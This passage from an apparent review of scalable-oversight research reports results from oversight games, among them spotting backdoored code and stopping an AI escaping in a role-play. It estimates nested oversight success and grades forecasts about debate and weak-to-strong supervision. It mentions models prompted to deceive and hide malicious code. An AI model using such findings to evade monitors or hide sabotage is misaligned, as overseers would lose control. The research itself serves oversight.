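| Backdoor code | Spot malicious changes in a program | Opponent rises much faster | 10.0% |
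| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-play | Overseer rises, opponent flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who picks at random is right half the time. Its estimate is 1.7 points better than guessing.

These figures account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In one of the paper's illustrations, the target model has a general rating 500 points above the overseer's and a game rating 300 points above it, and both slopes are 1. A single step succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps of 250 points, each succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. Three steps all succeed 16% of the time. Splitting the gap helps a little here, but estimated success in the four games still generally falls as the gap widens.

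The fitted lines are a forecast with a stated form and checkable numbers. But the measurements cover single steps in simple games, and the estimates extend the straight lines without an upper limit. The models tried to deceive only because a prompt told them to. In the backdoor game, the more capable models were better at writing code that worked but not at hiding malicious code.

### Refuted, untested or too vague

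Evidence that a technique hasn't delivered can mean three different things, and the forecasts in this section include an example of each:

| Forecast | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A strong debater helps any weaker judge | Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, and two of five pairs gained nothing on code | Refuted |
| Stronger debaters help the judge more | Clear on hidden passages, weak or absent elsewhere | Too vague to test |
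| Weak supervision can recover most of a much stronger model's ability | Nearly 80% on language tasks, far less on reward modelling | Not tested with superhuman models |
| Oversight success falls as the capability gap widens | Estimates from four simple games | Not tested in real oversight |

The refuted forecast is a strong reading of the 2018 argument, and its failure does not rule out weaker versions. Debate may still help judges above some level of ability.

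The forecasts not yet tested at larger scale could still come true, as could Howe and colleagues' forecast that defence will eventually need less compute than attack. Settling these forecasts will require someone to run the comparisons on bigger models. For weak supervision, a test on superhuman models would also lack an obvious ceiling for comparison, because nobody can supply the correct labels.

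Testing bigger models won't settle a vague forecast, because when an experiment finds no benefit from debate, a supporter can say that the debaters were too weak, the debates too short or the judge too well informed. Each explanation has been reasonable in some study. A testable forecast needs a task, a judge, a baseline, a range of debater sizes and a minimum gain. The condition from Elasky and colleagues comes closest to meeting these requirements, because a developer can measure the critic and the judge separately before running a debate. If the critic clearly outperforms the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims, but debate still doesn't help, the condition is wrong.
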